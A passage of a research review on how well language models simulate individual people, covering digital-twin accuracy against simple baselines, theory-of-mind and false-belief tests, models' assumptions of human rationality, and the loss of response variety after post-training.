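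The twins' accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for people's own second answers. The twins were therefore 88% as accurate as people's own second answers, very close to Park and colleagues' original figure. Toubia and colleagues presented this as an initial test and did not compare the twins with a predictor that ignores the person. Ahn and colleagues later reconstructed the calculation and added such a predictor, the item mean, which is the average answer to each question. It reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%, so the twins' high score does not show that they could tell people apart.

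Peng and colleagues, who include several of the dataset's creators, ran 19 new studies with the same participants between April and June 2025. The topics included algorithmic hiring, online privacy, political donations, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part in at least one study, and GPT-4.1 predicted their answers on 164 outcomes. Many of the materials were new, so the results could not have been in the model's training text.

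| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of the 14 demographic facts made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but the average of 0.20 is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the relation between height and intelligence, which is too weak to predict how a person will do in an exam from their height.

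The choice of model doesn't seem to explain the weak result, at least among the models of 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 at its least random setting, which reached 0.232. Replacing the record with a summary a tenth as long made little difference. Ahn and colleagues cite similarly low figures from other teams. Stojanov and colleagues found average correlations between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the persona, and another study found a median of 0.028. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, giving ordinary chat models a persona did not improve their predictions of individuals on Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour.

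The correlation was higher for cognitive tasks and questions about how people interact with technology than for political questions and questions where one answer would make a person look better than another. In those cases the twins tended to give the more respectable answer.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues described five patterns in the errors. Park and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 5.5 for most of them and found that some had become smaller or disappeared.

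Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers stayed too close to those the model gives without information about the person, a pattern they call insufficient individuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of fully informed twins differed on average by 0.175 from those of a model with an empty persona, but by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. This comparison is somewhat biased against the twins, because even a perfect twin could not match the noise in a person's answers. Even so, Park and colleagues' twins with interviews and survey answers were closer to the real person, matching the person 73% of the time and a model with no information 64% of the time. Twins with only demographic facts matched the person 61% of the time and the uninformed model 75% of the time.

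The predictions also tend towards stereotypes. Peng and colleagues' fully informed twins were only 0.132 away from twins given 14 demographic facts. Even with more than 500 answers from a woman in her sixties, the model responded much as it would for any woman of her age, party and income. In Park and colleagues' version of the test, twins based on the short self-written paragraph also leaned heavily towards the demographic prediction. The best-informed twins agreed slightly more often with the person, by 3.6 percentage points.

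The twins were more accurate for some groups than for others, which is known as representation bias. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education and income, political moderates, and people who attend religious services moderately often. With Claude Opus 5.5, adding interviews and survey answers reduced the accuracy gap between educational groups from 6.9 to 2.7 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. How consistently people answer also differs by 3.5 points between the educational groups, which may explain some of their accuracy gap.

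As examples of ideological bias, Peng and colleagues list opinions that the twins expressed more strongly than the people they simulated. The twins' answers showed more belief that people are fair and trustworthy, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare, more comfort with hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising. This is different from a bias towards one party. On 92 General Social Survey questions related to political ideology, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean in either direction.

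The last distortion, hyper-rationality, has been the most persistent. Peng and colleagues' twins showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they represented. In a newly designed experiment, they also showed no default effect, the tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. They showed a strong default effect in a classic, much-discussed experiment, probably because the model's training text included descriptions of the result. In an earlier study by Toubia and colleagues, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered that 54 African countries belong to the United Nations, compared with about 10% of people. Richer information did not correct this distortion in Park and colleagues' twins either. In the money games, their choices were still closer than real people's to the ones that would earn the most.

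### What the twins are worth to a researcher

Peng and colleagues also found a result that favours the twins. They trained XGBoost, a standard program for finding patterns in tables of data, to predict 106 of the outcomes from the same records. Unlike the twins, XGBoost needs some people's answers to a question before it can predict anyone else's, so they gave it the answers of 50 to 650 participants and tested it on the rest.

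The program needed about 180 participants' answers to match the twins' correlation. A language model could therefore rank people on a new question about as well as a conventional method could after surveying 180 people, which is useful to anyone deciding whom to interview or which question is worth asking. The twins did worse at predicting the level of the answers, and the conventional program needed only about 75 participants to match their accuracy. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, which Peng and colleagues put at roughly the error of a survey of ten people.

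Even with 650 participants, the program's correlation stayed below 0.29. The answers to the new questions may have been hard to predict from any data, or 500 answers about personality and reasoning may be of little use for predicting what someone thinks of targeted advertising. Peng and colleagues asked each new question only once, so they could not tell how much of the failure was due to noise.

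### How much of a person the twins miss

Ahn and colleagues addressed this with the questions that Twin-2K-500 had asked twice. They used 49 questions with ordered answer scales.

They found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, so the twins' poor scores were not mainly due to people answering inconsistently. Of those 61.2 percentage points, 54.8 were person-by-item signal, which is how a person deviates on particular questions. Only 6.4 were person signal, which is a person's general tendency to mark higher or lower numbers.

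The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, recovered about a third of the small person signal but only about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never saw, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, so more than half of it is predictable in principle.

The same pattern appeared in three other datasets. The table's last column is the squared correlation between predicted and real deviations. The accuracy measures differ between rows, so accuracy figures are comparable only within a row.

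| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of model | Accuracy of item mean | Variance in deviations explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3 |
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4 |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8 |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8 |

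The twins capture some information about the individual, but too little to make up for their errors about the average. When Ahn and colleagues matched each participant in Peng and colleagues' studies with the predictions made for someone else, the explained variance fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The explained variance was also higher when the model had more information about the person: 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record.

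GPT-3, the oldest and weakest model in the table, explained the most. It predicted four political attitudes, and Americans' political attitudes are closely correlated. The kind of question appears to matter more here than the power of the model.

### Missing information or unused information

The results for Twin-2K-500 vary sharply by question in the same way. Ten of the 49 questions asked how much people supported particular policies. On these, the twins recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, or about 24%. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, such as judgements about risks and gambles, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, or less than 1%. People were about equally consistent on both sets, so noisier answers can't explain the difference.

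One explanation is that the record lacks the necessary information. It includes each person's party and ideology, which reveal a lot about their views on immigration or taxes, but perhaps nothing in it helps predict how risky they consider a bicycle. The other explanation is that the record contains useful clues and the model fails to use them. Politics comes up constantly in training text, so a model has had many chances to learn which policies go with which party. It has had far fewer chances to learn how a high score on a "need for closure" scale relates to a taste for gambles. Ahn and colleagues say that their comparison can't show which explanation is right.

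If the information is missing, a better model would help little, and researchers should ask people different questions. If the information is present but the model doesn't use it, researchers need a better model or better training.

There is some evidence that the language model did not use all the predictive information in the records from which the twins were built. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that adds up many weak clues, to the same records. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the language model, and 9.0% in Peng and colleagues' studies, about twice as much.

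But the regression, unlike the model, learned from other participants' answers how the record relates to each question. If people with a high need for closure avoid gambles, the regression finds this in the data, while the model has to infer it from general knowledge. The comparison therefore shows that the records contain information the model missed, but not that a model could find it without seeing other people's answers. The regression also left about three quarters of the stable variance unexplained, either because the records don't contain the necessary information or because finding it takes a more flexible method.

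In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested how well models from 2024 could predict the answers of 800 people in the World Values Survey, which has respondents from more than 70 countries. They turned people's answers into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". They then gave a model up to 200 statements from one person and had it choose which statements the same person had made on 39 other questions.

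In the simpler version of the task, where random guessing would be right 45% of the time, GPT-4o was right 54.8% of the time with no information about the person. Demographic facts raised this to 60.3%, 50 statements to 60.6% and 200 statements to 63.5%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 64.7%, slightly below the 65.0% scored by always choosing the world's most common answer. With more finely graded options, GPT-4o with 200 statements fell further behind, scoring 35.6% against 48.7% for the most common answer.

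The statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 37% to 73% on religious values and from 54% to 72% on trust in other people and institutions, but accuracy on economic values stayed at 58%. Someone's views on prayer and the afterlife are a good guide to their other religious views, whereas their views on competition or inequality may be harder to predict from the rest of the survey. This fits the idea that a record helps only with related questions.

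However, Jiang and colleagues also found that a simple method predicted people's answers much more accurately from the same 200 statements. They found the other respondents who had made the most statements in common with the person, and predicted the answer most of them had given. This was right 70.4% of the time when they searched 1,600 people and 73.7% when they searched all of the roughly 92,000 available. Like Ahn and colleagues' regression, the method depended on other people's answers to the question. A small Llama model they fine-tuned on such answers did about as well, at 74.7%.

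*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), a study of personality, comes closer to separating the two explanations. The researchers gave four older models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral) people's Facebook posts and had them answer a 60-question personality test as the person who wrote the posts. They compared the results with answers the models gave without any posts and with typical scores in the population. Neither having the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the predictions. The models did best for people with average personalities and often placed very high or very low scorers near the middle.

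Di Cursi and colleagues then gave the models the person's actual trait scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 could produce answers that fit these scores, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. So the difficulty, at least for GPT-4, was in inferring the traits from the posts, either because the posts contained little information about them or because the model could not interpret the posts well. Interviews seem to be a richer source. On the same five traits, Park and colleagues' interview twins had an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for predicting the sample average, though their model was also far stronger.

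Rearranging a person's record without adding to it would test whether models overlook information already in it. The effects found so far are small and inconsistent. When a summary replaced the full record, Toubia and colleagues' twins lost about a point and a half of accuracy, while those of Peng and colleagues and Park and colleagues lost almost nothing. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) takes such differences as a sign that both the organisation and the length of a record matter.

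### Newer models and human judges

Park and colleagues' results with Claude Opus 5.5 are much more favourable than those of Peng and colleagues or Ahn and colleagues. On survey questions with ordered options, the correlation between participants and their best-informed twins was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between participants' own answers on the two occasions. The 0.64 is a polychoric correlation, which estimates how closely the attitudes behind the chosen options are related. It is usually higher than an ordinary correlation, but the difference between 0.64 and 0.20 is still large.

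Part of the contrast must come from the difference in questions. Park and colleagues predicted some answers to a general survey from other answers to the same survey and from an interview about the person's life and opinions. Peng and colleagues predicted reactions to new situations, mostly from tests of personality and reasoning. In the money games, which are closer to what Peng and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted answers no better than the sample average did.

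The stronger model may account for some of the rest. The conventional program that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' survey answers matched 72.6% of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 69.3% using the survey answers alone, without such training. Choosing the most common answer matched 59.3%, so the model achieved about three quarters of the program's gain over that baseline. GPT-4.1-mini, by contrast, explained only a third as much variance as Ahn and colleagues' regression. The two comparisons use different measures and different questions, so they are only suggestive. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on Peng and colleagues' public data would show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

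These studies judge the twins against how consistently people repeat their own answers, which is a strict standard. For many purposes it would be fairer to compare the twins with a friend or spouse predicting the same answers, but the matched studies did not collect such predictions. The only people asked to make predictions were 68 experts, mostly academics and managers, who estimated average results in five of Peng and colleagues' experiments. Their estimates of the effects on people were consistent with the real effects in all five experiments, but their estimates of the effects on the twins were wrong in three.

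## Experiments on whether models follow other people's beliefs, reasoning and choices

To predict a survey answer, a model may have to work out what the person has seen or heard, what they concluded from it and what they want. A wrong prediction doesn't show which of these steps failed. Psychologists study the steps separately, using short stories and simple choices in which they control what each person knows. Researchers now give the same tests to language models.

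### The false-belief test

The best-known test checks whether someone can distinguish another person's mistaken belief from the facts. In one version, a boy called Maxi knows his chocolate is in the blue cupboard. While he is out of the room, someone moves it to the green cupboard. The person being tested has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move. Children begin to get this right at about age four. In a control version, Maxi stays and watches, so the answer is the green cupboard. A good experiment uses both versions, since a program that always named the original place would otherwise get full marks.

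Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. A model that passes the test can work out a belief from a full account of what someone saw, but it needs no information about that particular person. Anyone in Maxi's place would look in the blue cupboard, so a model could ignore who Maxi is and always be right. An assistant also rarely gets a full account, because it has only what the user types and must infer what the user has read, forgotten or misunderstood.

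The first strong results came from GPT-4. Kosinski (2024) had an assistant who did not know the study's hypothesis write 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Kosinski argued the ability had emerged from training on language. Strachan and colleagues (2024) used a wider set of established tests, many of which were probably in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony and other non-literal language.

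Ullman (2023) showed that such successes could be fragile. In one classic story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label because they can't see inside. Ullman made small changes that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed the altered ones.

### Newer models on altered stories

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) repeated both kinds of test with GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, all of which can write out their reasoning before answering. On the classic stories, every model answered all the questions correctly except Grok-3-mini, which made a mistake about what one character thought another believed.

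They then wrote new stories with seven kinds of alteration based on Ullman's. Claude solved five of the seven kinds completely with reasoning turned on, and did worse with it turned off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, then corrected itself when asked why.

Nearly every model failed when a story was altered to make a container transparent or to put an object on top of something instead of inside it. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, he should see the flower at once. Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think such stories are hard because the reader has to picture the scene, but their test had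 only two questions for each alteration, too few to settle whether that is the reason.

Another possibility is that some reasoning models expect a false belief whenever a story resembles the classic test. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that fit this explanation. On reworded stories of the same type, OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the questions about characters who knew the truth. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, did worse on the false-belief questions (38.5%) than on the others (80.5%). An assistant with o1-preview's tendency would explain things its users already know.

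People also make mistakes on these tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used data from 613 people who each read one of 192 passages and completed its last sentence. They were right 82.7% of the time. The paper also tested 41 small and medium-sized open models by checking which location they gave a higher probability as the next word. The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points, which is consistent with the near-perfect scores of much larger models.

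Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". The effect was about as large in people as in the models, so people may have learned this bias from language.

### Whether a right answer reflects the whole situation

A model could answer one question correctly without keeping track of what everyone in the story knows. Zhu and colleagues (2024), whose work *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, looked for evidence of this tracking inside two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity during false-belief stories. The classifiers could recover both what the character believed and what was true, so even these small models represented the two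 separately.

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list the beliefs of every character in 895 stories, to find errors that a single question could miss. For example, suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also wrongly say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket.

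Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the stories correctly. Its lists of beliefs scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that falls when a model omits beliefs or adds wrong ones. In a second task, the researchers supplied the beliefs and the models labelled them. All ten models had trouble identifying whether a belief was private, shared or public, with accuracies between 56% and 75%. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still attributed knowledge of an event to a character who had been absent.

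The score of 61.6 is uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the models' ranking changed little.

An assistant also has to act on what it infers. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models goals such as making Liam believe that Ava is in the break room. The models could not talk to the characters, so they had to control what each character saw by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. Some goals required making a character believe something false, or believe something about another character's belief.

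GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform a comparison group of 40 people who had first passed two easy versions of the task. On tasks about false beliefs, GPT-5 did about as well when acting as when answering questions about the same situations, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when acting. The story's setting, such as a hospital or a wedding, should have made no difference, but it affected all the models' results more than people's.

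### When the user holds the false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether models can acknowledge a mistaken belief that the user states. Their test, KaBLE, has 13,000 questions about facts, knowledge and belief. In an example from Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), a user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the figure is a myth and asks for more context.

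Suzgun and colleagues first tested 15 models, then 24 for a journal article published in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises the later results. The newer models (GPT-4o and those released after it) correctly identified about 91% of both true and false statements. But they were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. For older models the figure was 38.6%.

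The results were very different when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…". A false belief then reduced the newer models' accuracy by only 1.6%, and the older models' by 15.5%. A model that can report Mary's mistaken belief can probably represent false beliefs, so its trouble with the user's probably has another cause. A likelier one is that post-training rewards assistants for correcting users, so they do it even when the question is about something else. To correct the myth about the brain, a model also has to recognize, to some extent, that the user believes it.

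James Zou, who led the study with Suzgun, told Stanford that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user, and that reasoning models were inconsistent too. Whatever the cause, the habit would be a problem if a doctor used an assistant to record what a patient believes about an illness. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

### How rational models expect people to be

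Knowing what someone believes isn't enough to predict what they will choose. A standard rule for choosing between gambles is to take the one with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. By this rule, $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $10 are equally good, because both are worth $5. People depart from the rule in consistent ways. For example, they tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and accept it when a gain is unlikely.

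In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models predict people's choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, each answered by at least 15 people. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3. Most of the models made predictions both immediately and after reasoning step by step.

| Choices or predictions | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
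|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, immediate | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, after reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, immediate | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, after reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's own choices | – | 0.48 |

After reasoning, the models predicted that people would follow the rule almost exactly, but people follow it only loosely. Reasoning slightly raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices, but it increased the average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. One reason may be that the predictions made after reasoning had everyone choosing the same option, whereas people's actual choices were divided. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

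They also tested the reverse problem, inferring what someone wants from what they choose. Taking one sweet when you could have had two others is stronger evidence that you like it than taking it when nothing else is on offer. People had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each showed a liking for one item, and GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning correlated with theirs at 0.97. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87.

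These two results are compatible because people also assume that others choose rationally, so a model can interpret choices as people do and still predict them badly. Earlier psychological research found that people expect others' choices to be closer to risk-neutral than they are. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' gambles, so their study doesn't show whether people would have predicted them better than the models did.

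Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments designed to reveal human biases, and studied the models' own answers rather than their predictions of people. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. Digital twins, which are meant to predict people, also tend to be too rational. Training on real choices can help. Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a model on the gambling data, and it predicted people's choices about as well as specialised programs do. They later extended this approach to many other experiments with a model called Centaur.

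### Average effects and their size

Many experiments measure the average effect of a message or a change of wording on people, which can be predicted without predicting how any individual will respond. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the correlation was no lower for experiments whose results had not yet been published. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, which a correlation does not show. A campaign could therefore use such a model to choose between two messages, but it would overestimate the effect of the message it chose.

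Companies already use simulated choices this way. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies for industry partners. In one, about 98% of simulated customers considered a cheaper introductory offer a good deal, but only about 51% would subscribe. When the researchers repeated a few studies with GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the models mostly agreed on which option did better. The researchers present these results as ideas to test on people. Agreement between models is weak evidence about people, because models can share an error, as all five of Liu and colleagues' models did.

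### Trading income against years of life

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can correctly predict how strong people's preferences are. Nearly everyone prefers a longer life and a higher income, so the direction of these preferences is easier to predict than how much income people would give up for extra years of life.

The researchers wrote 28 life stories of a few paragraphs each, covering work, family, friendships and death, and randomly varied details such as household income and age at death (60 to 90). For each choice, participants read two stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. Before the human results were public, GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, both with and without reasoning first.

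Abdel Haq and colleagues calculated the trade-off between longevity and income by dividing how strongly choices responded to longevity by how strongly they responded to income. GPT-5.4's immediate choices responded 1.84 times as strongly as people's did to longevity and 1.27 times as strongly to income. Relative to income, it valued longevity about 45% more than people did and avoiding hardship at work about 31% less. Both estimates are so imprecise that the true differences could be zero, and the researchers treat the results as a success. However, a 45% error would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on safer roads.

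GPT-5.4 did better on whole stories. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much income each of the 28 stories was worth, leaving aside the details they had varied. The values estimated from GPT-5.4's immediate choices explained 84% of the variation in those estimated from people's choices, and were on the same scale. But the order of the two stories affected GPT-5.4's choices about five times as strongly as people's, and in the opposite direction.

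Reasoning made the trade-offs worse. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did, although it became slightly better at predicting which story a person would choose. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to a story's most striking features, while weighing income against longevity may depend more on intuition.

### From the majority to one person

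GPT-5.4's choice predicted a participant's choice better than another participant's choice did. Two people shown the same pair agreed 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between people and GPT-5.4 was 0.33 for immediate choices and 0.36 after reasoning. Participants' choices were noisy, and they chose for themselves rather than trying to predict one another, so these results do not show that the model can predict people's choices better than other people can.

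Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated the noise by showing some people the same pair again four weeks later. The two choices correlated at 0.49. This matches what would happen if people followed their real preference 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random, since both choices would then reflect the preference 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With the noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the same life in a pair. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it chose immediately and 92% after reasoning, each with a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

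A model that always identified the majority's preference would still be wrong about one person in five. The same estimates imply that a forecaster who knew the majority's preferences perfectly would reach a correlation of about 0.41 with individual choices, compared with 0.70 for one who knew each person's own preferences perfectly. GPT-5.4's correlation was 0.36, close to the best possible for a forecaster who treats everyone alike.

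To get beyond that, a model has to learn from facts about the person. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each participant's age, gender, marital status and number of children, then added the participant's answers to eight questions about attitudes to money, work, risk and a long life. Neither the personal details nor the answers meaningfully improved the predictions. The researchers suspect that the model had little chance to learn how such facts relate to preferences, because much of its training text contains little or no information about who wrote it.

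## Experiments on why simulated people are too alike

Simulated people also tend to be too alike, as Pew's near-unanimous twins were. Researchers have blamed post-training, the way they ask the models questions, and the personas in the prompts. They can change one while holding the others roughly fixed to see how much each contributes.

### Post-training

In theory a base model should be good at variety, because its average penalty in training is lowest when its probabilities match how often people write each word. It assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose 60% of the people who begin a certain sentence end it with "agree" and 40% with "disagree". If the model gives these words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average penalty is 0.67. If it gives them 0.99 and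 0.01, the penalty is tiny when the word is "agree" but very large when it is "disagree", and the average rises to 1.85.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, therefore describe a base model as a mixture of personas. They write the probability of a reply u in a conversation c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z is the speaker's character and state of mind, which the text rarely spells out. The formula amounts to picking a speaker who might plausibly be taking part in this conversation, and then writing what that speaker would say. If the conversation so far reveals little, many speakers are plausible and the replies vary widely. Each further line makes some speakers less likely, so a sample of someone's writing narrows the mixture to people like them.

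Kang and colleagues argue that post-training disrupts the choice of speaker. Developers want an assistant with one consistent manner, so the conversation still affects the speaker's goals but has little effect on who the speaker is.

To test this, they compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They took conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and real chats with AI assistants, removed something a person had written, and had each model write eight replacements. The table gives the results on Reddit threads for three of the models.

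| Model | Perplexity of human replies | Perplexity of its own replies | Similarity to human replies (0 to 1) | Distinct replies out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 0.97 | 6.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.90 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 0.97 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 0.96 | 6.3 |
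| Qwen 3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.78 | 3.3 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. The post-trained Qwen 3 had a perplexity of about 3 on its own replies but 86 on real people's replies. The last column estimates how many of the eight replies differed in meaning. Post-training changed Mistral much less than Qwen, so the damage seems to depend on how a developer does the post-training.

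The comparison is imperfect because the prompts also differed. The post-trained models were instructed to reply as the user, while the base models just continued the conversation. The base models' replies also had higher perplexity than the human ones, which suggests that they tend to be too random. In one chat, the Mistral base model generated the question "How can we make you the me?" for the assistant.

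Post-trained models also overemphasized what they had been told about the user. In one collection of conversations, people planning a trip had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other speaker opened with "how are you doing today?", the human and the base model wrote only that they were fine. The post-trained model wrote that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Messages from post-trained models contained three to seven times as many preferences as those from people or base models.

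Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found a similar loss of variety in answers to fixed questions. They compared the probabilities Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 gave to each option with the share of people who chose it. On all six datasets of human responses, the post-trained version of each model matched people's answers less closely than the base version did.

However, post-training helps on some questions. *SimBench* (2025) sorted questions by how divided people were, using normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the options are equally popular. On questions where people largely agreed, post-training improved the simulation by up to 40 points on the benchmark's scale. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and vanished at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. A confident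 answer matches a nearly unanimous public better than an evenly divided one.

### Differences between people and uncertainty within them

A varied set of answers doesn't prove that the people behind it differ, because some or all of the variation may be noise. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) separates differences between people from noise using an experiment in which people chose the colour they most associated with a word, such as "chalk" or "obligation", on two occasions. On average, one person's two choices were closer together than two different people's choices, which wouldn't be expected if everyone were drawing from the same vague set of associations. The measure of this gap, based on how different the colours look, averaged 15.82.

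Murthy and colleagues then had ten open models, each with 7 billion parameters, simulate 150 participants naming colours for 199 words. None came near the human figure. The models formed five pairs, and one model in each pair had an extra stage of training on human or AI ratings, which lowered the measure by 0.495 on average. That is small next to 15.82, so most of the shortfall in these models must come from something else.

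The sameness could still come from an earlier part of post-training. Nearly all the models without the rating stage had already trained on example answers. The one true base model, Llama 2, was excluded because too many of its replies were unusable, so the study can't show whether base models have human-like variety on this task.

In the second experiment, Murthy and colleagues asked models questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and similar questions about American politicians. From people's answers, researchers had estimated that the probability of a population holding more than one concept of the same thing was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored well below both figures, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be especially careful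 about politics.

### How the question is put

As with Pew's twins, a model can also produce respondents who are too alike by making the best single guess for each of them, even if it knows the group's views accurately. Suppose it has learned that 60% of a group agree with a statement. If it is asked 100 times to answer as a member of that group, it may say "agree" every time, even though it would correctly say 60% if asked what share of the group agrees.

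*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measured how much the method of getting a distribution of answers from a model affects its accuracy. In the first test, the prompt gave the exact chance that a biased coin would land heads, but the probabilities the model assigned to "heads" and "tails" for a single flip were badly off. The model came much closer to the given chance when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the chance directly.

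They then had five models estimate the opinions of groups such as Democrats, women and the people of particular countries. The questions came from two survey collections and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The score is the share of answers that would have to change for the estimate to match the real distribution. In the example above, 100 simulated people who all agree would score 0.40, because 40 of them should have disagreed.

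| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in a row | Probabilities for a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
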